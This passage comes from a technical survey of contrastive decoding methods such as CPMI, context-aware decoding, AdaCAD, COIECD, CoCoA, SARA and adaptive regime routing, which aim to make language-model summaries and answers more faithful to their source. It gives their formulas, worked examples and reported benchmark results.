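FACTScore rose for both models and FactCC fell for both. Van der Poel and colleagues trust FACTScore more, because its labelling program was trained for XSum, while FactCC was trained only on CNN/DailyMail. FactCC's low correlation with human labels on XSum supports them, as does its balanced accuracy there (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported summaries). *FactKB* (Feng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2023) reports a balanced accuracy of 55.9, where guessing would give 50. The fall in FactCC is therefore weak evidence against CPMI. But FACTScore rose by only 0.002 for BART, the better of the two summarisers, and van der Poel and colleagues did not ask people to judge the summaries.

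CPMI's effect is clearer in the scores of individual tokens. In the 500 annotated references, it lowered BART's average score by 0.13 for the first token of an unsupported passage and by 0.07 for supported tokens. The drop was also 0.07 for later unsupported tokens, so CPMI's scores distinguished them from supported text no better than chance. These figures probably overstate CPMI's effect, because the team chose $\lambda$ and $\tau$ using the same 500 references.

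CPMI improved one model's summary of an article in the paper and made the other's worse. The article reports the trial of a driver who had been drinking and hit and killed a man on a motorbike. In BART's summary, CPMI changed "a man" to "a drink-driver", which is more specific and is supported by the article. In the smaller model's summary, CPMI replaced the driver causing a man's death with a crash that killed a couple, which is wrong.

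The threshold seems to protect the quality of the text. When van der Poel and colleagues subtracted the source-free term at every step in a preliminary run with the smaller model, ROUGE-L fell by 3.13%, compared with 0.977% with the threshold.

### Comparing with the topic alone

A language model without access to the article is a crude baseline. The word "warning" is not especially common in English, but it is common in news about the economy, and a summariser can learn that pattern in training. *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares each token's probability given the article with its probability given only the topic.

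The idea comes from *Surface Form Competition* (2021), a paper on choosing among possible answers to a question. The paper divides each answer's probability given the full question by its probability given a short phrase that provides only general context. For "The bar closed because", the short phrase would usually be just the ending, such as "because". The division keeps an answer from scoring highly merely for being likely after any "because".

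For summaries, Chae and colleagues describe the topic with three keywords, which a program extracts from the article, followed by the phrase "that is to say". If $k$ stands for this short prompt, the score is

$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid D, k, y_{<t}) - \lambda\, u_t \log p(y \mid k, y_{<t})$$

The entropy threshold works as in CPMI. The subtracted probability comes from a language model with 45 million parameters, about a ninth the size of BART, so it adds little computation.

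In one article, an adviser to the Scottish Chambers of Commerce expects many businesses to have a successful 2017. CPMI produced a summary in which the organisation "issued a warning about the outlook for the economy". Given the article's keywords, "Economy", "Businesses" and "GDP", the small model assigns a high probability to "warning". The penalty on that word is therefore larger, and the new summary correctly mentions a "successful" year.

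Over the whole XSum test set of 11,333 articles, the differences were small:

| Model | Decoding | AlignScore | FactCC | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Beam search | 60.02 | 21.43 | 35.90 |
| BART | CPMI | 60.09 | 21.53 | 35.90 |
| BART | Domain-conditional PMI | 60.78 | 21.82 | 35.81 |
| PEGASUS | Beam search | 59.28 | 22.02 | 38.02 |
| PEGASUS | CPMI | 59.31 | 21.91 | 38.01 |
| PEGASUS | Domain-conditional PMI | 59.40 | 22.09 | 38.06 |

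CPMI scored almost the same as beam search for both models. The domain-conditional version added 0.76 points of AlignScore for BART and 0.12 for PEGASUS, another summarisation model. The gain over CPMI for BART is statistically significant, but Chae and colleagues call the improvements "relatively modest". The 0.76 figure slightly overstates the gain, because they tried 18 phrases after the keywords, as well as no phrase, and it comes from the option with the highest AlignScore, "that is to say". The other options scored between 60.33 and 60.76, all above CPMI, with a typical gain over beam search of about half a point.

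The method depends on keywords that describe the topic without including the details. For the bakery article, "fire" and "business" would be good keywords because they raise the small model's probability for stock phrases about injuries, which increases the penalty on those phrases. "Lyon" would be a bad keyword because it would raise the small model's probability for "Lyon" too, and the correct city would lose its advantage. In a real case, the program's keywords for an article about a football manager who wanted new players were "bia", "falkirk" and "bi" ("Bia-Bi" is part of a player's name). None of these words relates to transfers, and the summary included a "January transfer window" that the article doesn't support.

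Chae and colleagues checked 500 of the steered summaries, using AlignScore to pick out suspicious ones and then judging those by hand. They found errors in 46.4%, and attributed about half of these errors to poor keywords.

### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding (CAD), developed by Shi and colleagues, applies the comparison at every step, without the threshold. It gets the source-free probabilities by running the same model on a prompt without the article, so it doesn't need the extra language model.

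Let $p_{\text{with}}(y)$ and $p_{\text{without}}(y)$ be the probabilities of token $y$ with and without the source, both computed after the same instruction and the same partial summary. CAD multiplies the ordinary probability by the ratio of the two, raised to a power $\alpha$:

$$p_{\text{CAD}}(y) \propto p_{\text{with}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{with}}(y)}{p_{\text{without}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

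The logarithm of the ratio is the PMI between the token and the source. The number $\alpha$, the contrast strength, sets how far the method pushes the model away from its source-free distribution. The sign $\propto$ means that the results still have to be divided by their total so that they add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log p_{\text{CAD}}(y) = (1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{with}}(y) - \alpha \log p_{\text{without}}(y) + \text{constant}$$

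A token's log-probability is its logit $z$ minus a number that is the same for every token in that distribution (the logarithm of the softmax's denominator). These numbers disappear into the constant, so logits can replace the log-probabilities, and the softmax takes care of the division:

$$p_{\text{CAD}} = \text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\, z_{\text{with}} - \alpha\, z_{\text{without}}\big]$$

With $\alpha$ = 0, CAD is ordinary decoding. If the source has no effect on the probabilities at some step, the two sets of logits give the same distribution, so CAD changes nothing at that step, however large $\alpha$ is.

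One of Shi and colleagues' examples is an article about the death of the Irish actor Mick Lally, who played Miley Byrne in the soap opera *Glenroe*. It gives no age for him, but the ordinary summary has him dying "aged 82". Suppose that a model has written "The actor Lally, who was" and can continue with "82", "in" (as in "in the soap opera *Glenroe*") or "on" (as in "on Irish television"). With invented probabilities and $\alpha$ = 0.5, the calculation is:

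| Next token | With the source | Without the source | Ratio | Ratio to the power 0.5 | Product | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.327 | 0.31 |
| in | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.414 | 0.39 |
| on | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 0.323 | 0.30 |

The product column is the probability with the source multiplied by the adjusted ratio. Dividing each product by the column's total of 1.063 gives the steered probabilities. Reports of a death normally give an age, so "82" is even more likely without the article than with it. CAD lowers the probability of "82" from 0.40 to 0.31, making it less likely than "in". Greedy decoding would now avoid the error, but sampling would still produce "82" almost a third of the time.

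A larger $\alpha$ would push "82" down further, but above about 1.9 it would also move "on" ahead of "in", because the source raises the probability of "on" by a larger factor. At very high values of $\alpha$, CAD behaves like PMI alone, and tokens like "Claire" can rank first.

Dividing the logarithmic form of the CAD formula by $1+\alpha$ keeps the tokens in the same order and gives a weighted PMI score, $\log p_{\text{with}} - \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\log p_{\text{without}}$. CAD with $\alpha$ = 0.5 therefore ranks the tokens at each step as the PMI score does with $\lambda$ = 1/3. Van der Poel and colleagues chose a $\lambda$ of only 0.13 for their smaller model and used it only above the threshold, so CAD steers the summary much more strongly. That may be one reason why its reported effects are larger.

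In random sampling, the factor $1+\alpha$ by itself sharpens the distribution, as a lower temperature does. If the source-free distribution were completely flat, CAD with $\alpha$ = 0.5 would only lower the temperature from 1 to 0.67.

Image generators use the same formula, called classifier-free guidance, to make a picture match its description more closely. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) applies a closely related version to language models, comparing the model with and without its prompt. Unlike image generators, language models need no extra training to work without the prompt, because they can start from a later point in the text.

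### What removing the source means

For XSum, Shi and colleagues' full prompt consists of the article and the instruction "Summarize the article in one sentence," and their source-free prompt is the instruction alone. *CoCoA* (2025), a paper on a later contrasting method, does the same for CNN/DailyMail, so the model has to "summarize the document in three sentences" when there is no document. The model then predicts how a typical summary would continue from the words so far. This is a reasonable way to find out what the model tends to write regardless of the source, although the instruction no longer makes sense.

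In question answering, removing the source often changes the instruction as well, because "answer using the passage" has to become "answer the question". Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, separated the two effects on six models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families. They either replaced the passage with an unrelated one or kept it and told the model to ignore it, then measured how far each change lowered the log-probability of the tokens the model had chosen with the full prompt. Swapping the passage had a median effect 22 times as large as reversing the instruction, and accounted for 85% of the drop from removing the passage. So the contrast in CAD comes mostly from the source, as intended.

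The second run of the model adds fairly little work because the prompt without the source is short. In question answering, *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAD used 18% more tokens than ordinary sampling. For an average CNN/DailyMail article and summary, the increase would be about 10%. The delay may be longer than these figures suggest, since the model has to compute two sets of scores for every token it writes.

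### The original results for CAD

Shi and colleagues tested CAD on eight models from four families: OPT, GPT-Neo, LLaMA and FLAN-T5. The comparison was with nucleus sampling at a threshold of 0.9, and CAD sampled in the same way from the steered probabilities, with $\alpha$ = 0.5 throughout. In each cell, the score without CAD comes before the score with it:

| Model | FactKB, CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-L, CNN/DailyMail | FactKB, XSum | ROUGE-L, XSum |
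|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B | 77.8 → 84.1 | 22.0 → 27.4 | 47.2 → 64.9 | 16.4 → 18.2 |
| OPT 30B | 81.7 → 87.0 | 22.2 → 28.4 | 38.2 → 45.6 | 17.4 → 19.5 |
| GPT-Neo 3B | 80.5 → 87.5 | 24.3 → 27.7 | 54.0 → 65.1 | 17.6 → 18.1 |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 68.3 → 77.5 | 18.7 → 24.5 | 42.2 → 63.3 | 14.9 → 19.0 |
| LLaMA 13B | 80.2 → 90.8 | 27.1 → 32.6 | 53.5 → 73.4 | 19.0 → 21.1 |
| LLaMA 30B | 76.8 → 87.8 | 25.8 → 31.8 | 47.7 → 66.4 | 18.7 → 22.0 |
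| FLAN-T5 3B | 90.2 → 93.9 | 25.5 → 26.1 | 31.9 → 35.9 | 18.8 → 19.5 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 90.4 → 93.1 | 25.4 → 27.1 | 29.8 → 35.0 | 19.4 → 20.0 |

Every score rose for every model. For LLaMA-30B on CNN/DailyMail, FactKB rose from 76.8 to 87.8, the 14.3% gain reported in the paper's abstract, and ROUGE-L rose from 25.8 to 31.8. These gains are far larger than those of CPMI or the domain-conditional method, but they are over a weaker baseline. The baseline here was nucleus sampling, which did worst in Wan and colleagues' comparison of ordinary decoding methods, while the two PMI methods were compared with beam search.

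The rise in ROUGE-L fits that explanation. More faithful summaries often score lower on ROUGE, so a rise of six points suggests that the unsteered summaries were poor in other ways too. Choosing words less randomly would have improved them even without a contrast. The models were also not strong summarisers by the standards of the time. LLaMA-30B with CAD reached a ROUGE-L of 22.0 on XSum, while BART, which was trained on that dataset, scores about 37 with beam search.

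FactKB is more accurate than FactCC on these datasets. Feng and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of about 77 on each. It still misclassifies nearly a quarter of the summaries, but a consistent rise in its scores across eight models and two datasets is unlikely to be noise.

The two FLAN-T5 models, the only ones trained to follow instructions, gained least. On CNN/DailyMail they started above 90 on FactKB and had little room to improve. On XSum they started lower than all the others but gained only about 4 or 5 points, while the others gained between 7 and 21. Almost all the models now used for summaries are trained to follow instructions, so the FLAN-T5 results may better indicate how CAD affects them. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier.

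CAD had its clearest effect when the source contradicted what the model had learned. Shi and colleagues tested this with NQ-Swap, a set of questions with passages in which the right answer has been replaced by another name. A faithful model should answer with the replacement. With greedy decoding and $\alpha$ = 1, CAD raised LLaMA-30B's share of such answers from 9.6% to 37.7%. The test involved no sampling, so the gain can't come from sharper probabilities. Across OPT models, the benefit grew with model size on NQ-Swap but stayed about the same on CNN/DailyMail.

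When the passage agreed with what the model had learned, CAD sometimes lowered the model's score. On the unaltered questions, the larger FLAN-T5 model's score fell from 85.5% to 82.5%, though Shi and colleagues point out that the model had seen this dataset in training. *Two Views, Two Strengths* found a similar pattern in newer models, where CAD raised scores by 7.8 points on altered passages and lowered them by 2.1 on ordinary ones.

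The loss follows from the formula. Suppose an article describes talks in Paris and also mentions a delegate from Geneva. For the place of the talks, the model gives Paris a probability of 0.60 and Geneva 0.40. Without the article, it gives them 0.70 and 0.30. CAD lowers the probability of Paris, the correct answer, because its ratio, 0.60/0.70, is below 1. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, Paris still leads by 0.55 to 0.45, but with $\alpha$ = 1, Geneva leads by 0.51 to 0.49. Later methods therefore vary the strength from one word to the next.

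## How strong should the push towards the source be at each word?

A fixed contrast strength can correct one word and spoil another. Wang and colleagues showed this by testing Llama3-70B, a 2024 model from Meta, on two sets of questions with altered passages. In NQ-Swap, the passage contradicts the usual answer. For NQ-Synth, they had the model answer 500 questions without a passage, then edited each passage to match its answer. For example, when the model answered that the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* had 22 episodes, the edited passage gave 22 instead of the correct 23. The source and the model's memory therefore agreed, even when both were wrong. With $\alpha$ = 1, CAD raised accuracy on NQ-Swap from 51.6% to 79.6%, but cut it on NQ-Synth from 88.2% to 64.0%. Researchers call this damage over-correction.

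CAD can also lower accuracy when the passages are unaltered. In *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024) sorted ordinary questions by whether the passage conflicted with what the model knew. Where there was no conflict, CAD lowered accuracy from 73.1% to 67.5% for LLaMA2-13B and from 52.2% to 35.7% for a FLAN-T5 model with 3 billion parameters.

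### Why CAD changes answers that were already right

CAD should change nothing when the source only confirms what the model would have written, but it still has an effect. To find out why, Wang and colleagues measured how much steering reorders the tokens. At each step they ranked the 20 most likely tokens before and after steering, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A method that responds to conflict should give a lower correlation on NQ-Swap, where the source contradicts the model, than on NQ-Synth, where it agrees. For CAD, the correlation was 0.56 on NQ-Swap and 0.57 on NQ-Synth, so it reordered the tokens about as much when there was no conflict to correct.

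The likely reason is that a passage changes more than the answer. It also makes its own wording more probable. Suppose that the passage and the model agree on 22 episodes, and that the model can start its answer with "22" or with "The", the first word of a sentence in the passage. With invented probabilities and $\alpha$ = 1:

| Next token | With the source | Without the source | Ratio | Product |
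|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 1.07 |
| The | 0.05 | 0.001 | 50 | 2.50 |

"The" gets the highest score, although the model gave it a probability of only 0.05. In a similar real case, Llama3-70B with CAD was asked how many steps the CN Tower has and replied with a sentence about a man who climbed the stairs in 1989.

Some of the damage comes from the choice of $\alpha$ = 1, which suits NQ-Swap. When Wang and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ separately for five ordinary question-answering datasets, the best value was 0.25 for some and 0.5 for others. Tuning raised the average accuracy of Llama3-8B with CAD from 43.3% at $\alpha$ = 1 to 59.2%. Greedy decoding without steering still did better, at 62.9%.

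Summaries also suffer when the push is too strong. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SARA*, varied $\alpha$ for the 3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo on CNN/DailyMail:

| $\alpha$ | FactKB | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.5 | 26.3 |
| 0.1 | 76.4 | 28.3 |
| 0.3 | 82.3 | 30.4 |
| 0.5 | 83.6 | 30.7 |
| 0.7 | 81.5 | 30.1 |
| 1 | 73.9 | 28.4 |

The best strength for this model was 0.5, the value Shi and colleagues used. Raising it to 1 removed about three quarters of the gain in FactKB.

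### AdaCAD: more steering where the distributions differ

AdaCAD, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed, keeps CAD's formula but computes a new $\alpha$ for every token. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Let $P$ be the distribution with the source, $Q$ the source-free distribution and $M$ their average. Then

$$\alpha_t = \text{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{M(y)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_y Q(y)\log_2\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)}$$

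The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common.

On the altered questions, AdaCAD's highest $\alpha$ within an answer averaged 0.45 on NQ-Swap and 0.28 on NQ-Synth, so the method did respond to conflict. Its rank correlations, 0.86 and 0.94, were much higher than CAD's, so it changed the model's preferences less on both datasets. Its accuracy on NQ-Synth was 86.4%, close to the 88.2% of greedy decoding. On NQ-Swap it reached 62.8%, a gain less than half as large as CAD's. On the five ordinary datasets, AdaCAD averaged 62.6% with Llama3-8B, about the same as greedy decoding, so varying the strength seems to have removed the harm that CAD did there.

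In longer texts, the divergence tends to be low for the first few tokens, perhaps because many summaries open in similar ways. Wang and colleagues therefore set a lower bound of 0.3, roughly the highest divergence that they saw on questions without a conflict:

$$\alpha_t = \max(\text{JSD}(P, Q),\ 0.3)$$

They call this a warm-up, but the formula applies it to every token. AdaCAD therefore never returns to ordinary decoding during a summary.

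The lower bound can matter more than the divergence. Take two invented cases from the explanation of PMI and CAD, the city of the bakery fire and the age of the actor Mick Lally:

| Case | Likeliest token with the source | JSD | Choice with $\alpha$ = JSD | Choice with $\alpha$ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City of the fire | Paris | 0.18 | Paris | Lyon |
| Lally's age | 82 | 0.03 | 82 | in |

The divergence alone would not correct either error. It measures how much the source changes the whole distribution, not whether the source supports the leading token. The article about Lally doesn't mention his age, so it barely changes the probability the model gives to an age, and the divergence is small. Additions of this kind are common in summaries, and a strength based on divergence is likely to be too weak there. At a name like Claire Morel, the divergence would be large, but a model given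 the article would probably get the name right anyway.

Wang and colleagues tested AdaCAD on 500 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and on TofuEval, which asks for summaries of interviews and meetings on a given topic. About a quarter of the TofuEval topics are marginal to the conversation. The AlignScore results for Llama3-70B were:

| Decoding | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
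| Greedy | 91.44 | 85.28 | 76.66 |
| CAD, $\alpha$ = 0.5 | 91.01 | 84.34 | 83.93 |
| COIECD | 85.49 | 73.81 | 75.24 |
| ConfCD | 87.03 | 77.98 | 76.97 |
| AdaCAD | 94.97 | 85.81 | 85.07 |

AdaCAD had the highest score on all three datasets. The paper's abstract gives its average gain as 6.19 points, which is the mean of its leads over the four other methods. AdaCAD's lead was smallest against CAD (2.19 points) and greedy decoding (4.16), and much larger against COIECD (10.44) and ConfCD (7.96), a method that sets $\alpha$ from the model's confidence. COIECD and ConfCD did worse on average than greedy decoding, so including them inflates the figure. For somebody who now uses greedy decoding, the relevant average gain is 4.16 points, with gains of 8.41 on TofuEval, 3.53 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.53 on XSum.

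These results are for the base model, which was not trained to follow instructions. With the instruction-tuned version of Llama3-70B, AdaCAD beat greedy decoding by an average of about 2.0 points and CAD by 0.1. As with CAD, the instruction-tuned results are the better guide to current use. The evidence for AdaCAD is stronger when the source contradicts the model's memory. Zhang and colleagues found that AdaCAD was often more effective on NQ-Swap than their own competing method.

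### COIECD: two groups of tokens

COIECD, the method of Yuan and colleagues, treats tokens differently within the same step. It rests on the observation that natural text tends to be neither very predictable nor very surprising. If a token falls outside the normal range, COIECD takes this as a sign of conflict between the source and the model's memory. With $g(y)$ for the PMI, $\log p_{\text{with}}(y) - \log p_{\text{without}}(y)$, the score is

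$$\text{score}(y) = \begin{cases} \log p_{\text{without}}(y) + \alpha\, g(y) & \text{inside the range} \\ \log p_{\text{with}}(y) + \alpha\, g(y) & \text{outside the range} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha$ = 1, tokens inside the range get the score $\log p_{\text{with}}(y)$, as in ordinary decoding. Tokens outside the range get the same score as in CAD.

To find the range, COIECD takes each token's surprise, $-\log p_{\text{with}}(y)$, subtracts the entropy of the source-free distribution, and passes the results through a softmax. A token is inside the range if its value is at least four times the lowest value and at most a quarter of the highest. The entropy is the same for every token at a given step, and subtracting the same number from every input doesn't change a softmax's output. The source-free distribution therefore has no effect on the test, which depends only on the probabilities with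 the source. The leading tokens count as conflicting when the second most likely token has more than a quarter of the probability of the most likely one. Paris at 0.48 and Lyon at 0.32 would both count. As printed, the test mainly finds steps where the model is undecided, which makes it similar to the entropy threshold in CPMI.

COIECD limited over-correction in question answering. On questions without a conflict, it lowered LLaMA2-13B's accuracy by 0.7 points, while CAD lowered it by 5.6. On questions with a conflict, COIECD raised accuracy by 1.4 points and CAD by 2.1.

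Yuan and colleagues did not test COIECD on summaries. Wang and colleagues did, with $\alpha$ set to 0.5, the usual value for CAD in summarisation. In COIECD, this value changes the score inside the range to the average of $\log p_{\text{with}}$ and $\log p_{\text{without}}$, which reduces the source's influence on those tokens by pulling them halfway towards the source-free distribution. This may explain why COIECD scored 11.5 points below greedy decoding on XSum. AdaCAD's lead over COIECD, the largest of the four leads in the 6.19 average, is therefore weak evidence for AdaCAD.

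### CoCoA: three signals instead of one

*CoCoA* argues that the Jensen-Shannon divergence misses subtle conflicts, and combines three other signals. One is the Rényi divergence, which also measures the distance between the two distributions but can give more weight to unlikely tokens. Another is the entropy gap, which shows how much the source reduces the model's uncertainty. The last is the margin between the two likeliest tokens with the source. From these signals CoCoA computes a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and uses it to mix the distributions:

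$$q(y) \propto p_{\text{with}}(y)^{\lambda}\; p_{\text{without}}(y)^{1-\lambda}$$

The intention is that $\lambda$ should approach 1 when the conflict is large and the source points clearly to one token.

CoCoA has the best reported results of any method here. With Llama3-70B, its accuracy was 80.8% on NQ-Swap, where the source and the model's memory disagree, and 86.6% on NQ-Synth, where they agree. It matched CAD on the first and AdaCAD on the second. Its summaries had higher AlignScores than AdaCAD's, by 0.7 points on CNN/DailyMail, 2.1 on XSum and 1.3 on TofuEval.

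It is unclear what produced these numbers. The printed formula for $\lambda$ makes the weight fall as the conflict grows, the opposite of what the text describes. Even with $\lambda$ = 1, the mixture is only the ordinary distribution with the source, so the formula could hardly have added 29 points to greedy decoding on NQ-Swap. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, examined the public code and found that it implements a different method. By default, it fixes $\lambda$ at 0.5 and adds the PMI at full strength, which is equivalent to CAD with $\alpha$ = 0.5.

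Jiang and colleagues also got much worse results for CoCoA in their own tests. On Natural Questions, the dataset behind NQ-Swap, the *CoCoA* paper reports a rise from 44.6% with greedy decoding to 49.3% for Llama3-8B, while Jiang and colleagues measured a fall from 31.6% to 22.2%. The greedy scores differ by 13 points, so the test set-ups clearly differed, but CoCoA also scored below greedy decoding on average for the other three base models that Jiang and colleagues tried. Its lead over AdaCAD on summaries needs another test before anyone relies on it.

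### SARA: learning the weights

AdaCAD, COIECD and CoCoA all use a formula that their developers chose by hand. SARA learns how strongly to steer. At each step, it runs the model with the full article, with a selection of key sentences from the article, and with neither. A separate extractive summariser picks the key sentences. If $z$ stands for the logits, the new distribution is

$$\text{softmax}\big[(1+a)(b\, z_{\text{with}} + c\, z_{\text{key}}) - a\, z_{\text{without}}\big], \qquad b + c = 1$$

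The number $a$ corresponds to CAD's $\alpha$, while $b$ and $c$ divide the emphasis between the whole article and its key sentences. A small added network sets all three for each token, using the language model's internal features. Liu and colleagues trained this network by reinforcement learning, rewarding summaries with high ROUGE and FactKB scores. The language model's weights stay the same, but SARA, unlike CAD and AdaCAD, needs training data with reference summaries.

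For GPT-Neo on CNN/DailyMail, SARA scored 85.17 on FactKB, compared with 83.60 for CAD and 70.49 for ordinary decoding. Most of its lead over CAD came from the key sentences. Replacing the article with only those sentences and fixing the strength at 0.5 gave a score of 84.82, so learning the weights for each token added 0.35. Even that gain may come from training on the test measure, since FactKB was part of the reward. When Liu and colleagues removed it, the learned weights scored 84.60, slightly below the best fixed ones.

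The gains were smaller for instruction-tuned models. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, SARA was 0.12 points ahead of CAD on CNN/DailyMail and 0.82 behind on WikiHow, a collection of how-to articles. The results were more favourable to SARA when GPT-4, which wasn't used in the training, ranked GPT-Neo's summaries of CNN/DailyMail for faithfulness. SARA came first 60% of the time and CAD 31%. But this comparison can't separate the effect of the learned weights from that of the key sentences.

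### One formula for the contrasting methods

Jiang and colleagues showed that CAD, AdaCAD, COIECD and CoCoA are versions of one formula, which they call a power family:

$$q_\tau(y) \propto p_{\text{without}}(y)^{1-\tau}\; p_{\text{with}}(y)^{\tau}$$

At $\tau = 0$ the model ignores the source, and at $\tau = 1$ it decodes as usual. Values in between mix the distributions with and without the source, which the paper calls interpolation. Above 1, the exponent on the source-free distribution is negative, so the formula pushes the model away from that distribution (extrapolation).

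| Method | Value of $\tau$ |
|---|---|
| CAD | $1 + \alpha$ |
| AdaCAD | 1 + JSD, so between 1.3 and 2 in summaries |
| COIECD | $\alpha$ or $1 + \alpha$, depending on the token |
| CoCoA, as printed | $\lambda$, between 0 and 1 |
| CoCoA, public code | 1.5 |

SARA also fits if it uses the full article alone, with $\tau = 1 + a$.

The effect of $\tau$ is easiest to see in log-odds, the logarithm of one token's probability divided by another's. Write $\ell_{\text{with}}$ and $\ell_{\text{without}}$ for the log-odds of the same two tokens with and without the source. The number that makes the probabilities add up to 1 is the same for both tokens and cancels, which leaves

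$$\ell(\tau) = (1-\tau)\,\ell_{\text{without}} + \tau\,\ell_{\text{with}} = \ell_{\text{with}} + (\tau - 1)(\ell_{\text{with}} - \ell_{\text{without}})$$

The log-odds change linearly with $\tau$, from their value without the source at $\tau$ = 0 to their value with it at $\tau$ = 1. Above 1 they keep moving in the same direction, without limit. In the bakery example, the log-odds of Lyon over Paris are −2.48 without the article and −0.41 with it. They reach zero at a $\tau$ of about 1.2, and above that the model writes "Lyon".

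Jiang and colleagues use the line to argue against extrapolation. They analyze a model with a wrong memory and a correct source, and assume that the right token already leads once the model sees the source. The model then switches from the wrong token to the right one somewhere below $\tau$ = 1, and a higher value adds only risk. This assumption is often fair for question answering with a short, clear passage. It doesn't hold in the bakery example, where Paris still leads with the article in the prompt and no value below 1 would correct it. Many errors in summaries may be of this kind, since the model makes them with the whole document available.

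### Summaries that run on or stop early

A model ends its text by choosing a special stop token, so steering also affects length. Suppose that a summary has reached the end of a sentence. With the source, the log-odds of continuing over stopping are −0.2, so greedy decoding would stop. Without the source they are −1.2, perhaps because the model has little more to say when there is no article to draw on. With $\tau$ = 1.5, which is CAD at its usual strength for summaries, the log-odds become

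$$-0.2 + 0.5 \times (-0.2 - (-1.2)) = +0.3$$

Continuing is now about 1.35 times as likely as stopping, so the summary runs on. The steering has raised the probability of extra words as if the source supported them, when the source only made it easier to keep writing. If the preferences are reversed, to 0.2 with the source and 1.2 without it, the result is −0.3 and the summary stops early.

Jiang and colleagues found both effects in short answers. When asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama3-8B answered "Sudan" at $\tau$ = 0.75, but at $\tau$ = 2 it copied a long sentence from the passage that began with "Sudan". Qwen2.5-7B stopped too soon, shortening "Greenland shark" to "Greenland" and "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". Mistral-7B sometimes produced rows of underscores or fragments of web pages, which suggests that the negative exponent had promoted tokens that were very unlikely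 to begin with.

These failures make the over-correction results harder to interpret. Exact match, the usual accuracy measure in these tests, counts a correct answer with extra words as wrong. Llama3-8B's exact-match score fell from 82% at $\tau$ = 0.75 to 21% at $\tau$ = 2 on questions where a correct passage agreed with the model's memory. Some of that drop must come from cases like the pyramids, where the model still had the right answer. A summary with an extra sentence can still be faithful, so the loss in summarization may be smaller than the question-answering figures suggest.

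Summaries that run on sometimes include invented content. Wang and colleagues give an example from TofuEval, a city council meeting where the prompt asked for a summary of under 50 words on "Fiscal Year 2016". With CAD, Llama3-70B copied a line of the transcript, then added a speech that isn't in the transcript, in which a new speaker introduced himself as the city manager and brought in the director of financial management. With AdaCAD, the output was a single sentence saying that the council had received and filed the budget report.

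### When the source is wrong

Several methods from 2026 decide whether to steer before deciding how much. In *Accept or Repair*, Lee and colleagues keep the model's initial answer if the passage supports it, and otherwise use the contrast to repair it. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee and colleagues set separate strengths for the passage and the instruction. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies a confidence-based contrast to answers that draw on retrieved documents.

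Jiang and colleagues go further and let the model move away from the source. Their method, adaptive regime routing (ARR), compares the highest token probability with the source to the highest without it. If the source makes the model more confident, ARR extrapolates, and otherwise it moves back towards the source-free distribution. The size of the move is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, on a scale from 0 to 1:

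$$\tau_t = \begin{cases} 1 + \text{JSD} & \text{if } \max p_{\text{with}} > \max p_{\text{without}} \\ 1 - \text{JSD} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To test it, they built TriState-Bench, a set of questions about people, places and scientific terms. They first put three versions of each question to a model without a passage, to find out which facts it reliably knew or didn't know. They then tested three situations, with 400 questions each. In correction, the model is wrong and the passage is right. In resistance, the model is right and the passage is wrong. In agreement, both are right. The exact-match scores with greedy decoding and then with ARR were:

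| Model | Correction | Resistance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 59.5 → 75.0 | 4.5 → 33.3 | 64.8 → 76.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.3 → 88.0 | 5.3 → 22.5 | 82.8 → 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5 → 85.8 | 1.0 → 15.8 | 86.0 → 88.3 |
| Llama2-13B | 86.5 → 84.3 | 1.8 → 17.0 | 93.8 → 93.8 |

CAD, AdaCAD, COIECD and CoCoA all scored below 3.5 on resistance. ARR did much better, though it still failed on at least two thirds of the resistance questions. But with ARR, three of the four models became slightly worse at accepting a correct passage. For the instruction-tuned Llama2-13B, the correction score fell by 17.8 points.

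Resistance is a sensible goal for question answering, where the user wants to know what is true. If a passage names Lyon as the capital of France, a good system should still answer "Paris" when asked for the capital. A faithful summary, however, should say that the passage names Lyon, because replacing the city would hide the mistake from a reader who wants to know what the document says. A low resistance score is therefore not a fault in a summariser and may even be a good sign.

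ARR could add errors to summaries. Suppose a model gives Lyon a probability of 0.55 and Paris 0.45 with the bakery article, but 0.05 and 0.95 without it. Greedy decoding with the article correctly picks Lyon. But the model is more confident without the article, so ARR moves back towards the source-free distribution. The divergence is 0.24, so $\tau$ is 0.76, and the log-odds of Lyon over Paris drop from +0.20 to −0.56. The summary now places the fire in Paris. ARR may similarly reduce the source's influence at many unsupported details, where the summary needs it most, because van der Poel and colleagues found that models with the source are most uncertain at the first token of an unsupported passage.

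## What happens when words found in the source are boosted directly?

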